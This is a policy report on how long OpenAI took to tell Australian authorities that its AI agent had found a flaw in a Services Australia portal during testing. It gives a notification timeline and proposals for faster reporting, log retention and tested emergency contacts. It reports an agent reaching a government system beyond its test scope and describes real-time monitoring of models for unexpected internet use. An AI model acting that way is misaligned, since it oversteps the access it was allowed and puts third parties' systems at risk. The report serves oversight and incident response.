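| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had reported the breach; OpenAI had recorded it by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had the email, but senior officials did not know |

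OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Services Australia's security team first looked at the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. But the flaw was there for at least 83 days before the agency heard about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. An agency that deletes its server logs after 60 days would also have lost the records of a breach by the time a warning arrived 83 days later. Military offices should keep server logs for at least a year.

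Faster notice was possible. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had let it tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The Australian government has since decided to require such reports, though its announcement did not give a deadline or define when a model is out of control. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

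If the American 72-hour rule had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the rule probably wouldn't apply even if a contractor's agent broke into a DoD server, because it mainly covers incidents on the contractor's own systems. One of the pending Senate bills would require some reports of dangerous behaviour, but a programme office can already require such reports in its contracts.

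The office should also give each supplier a telephone number that someone answers even at night, and test it once or twice a year with a made-up warning. The test should measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can switch off the mail tool or call the drone's commander.
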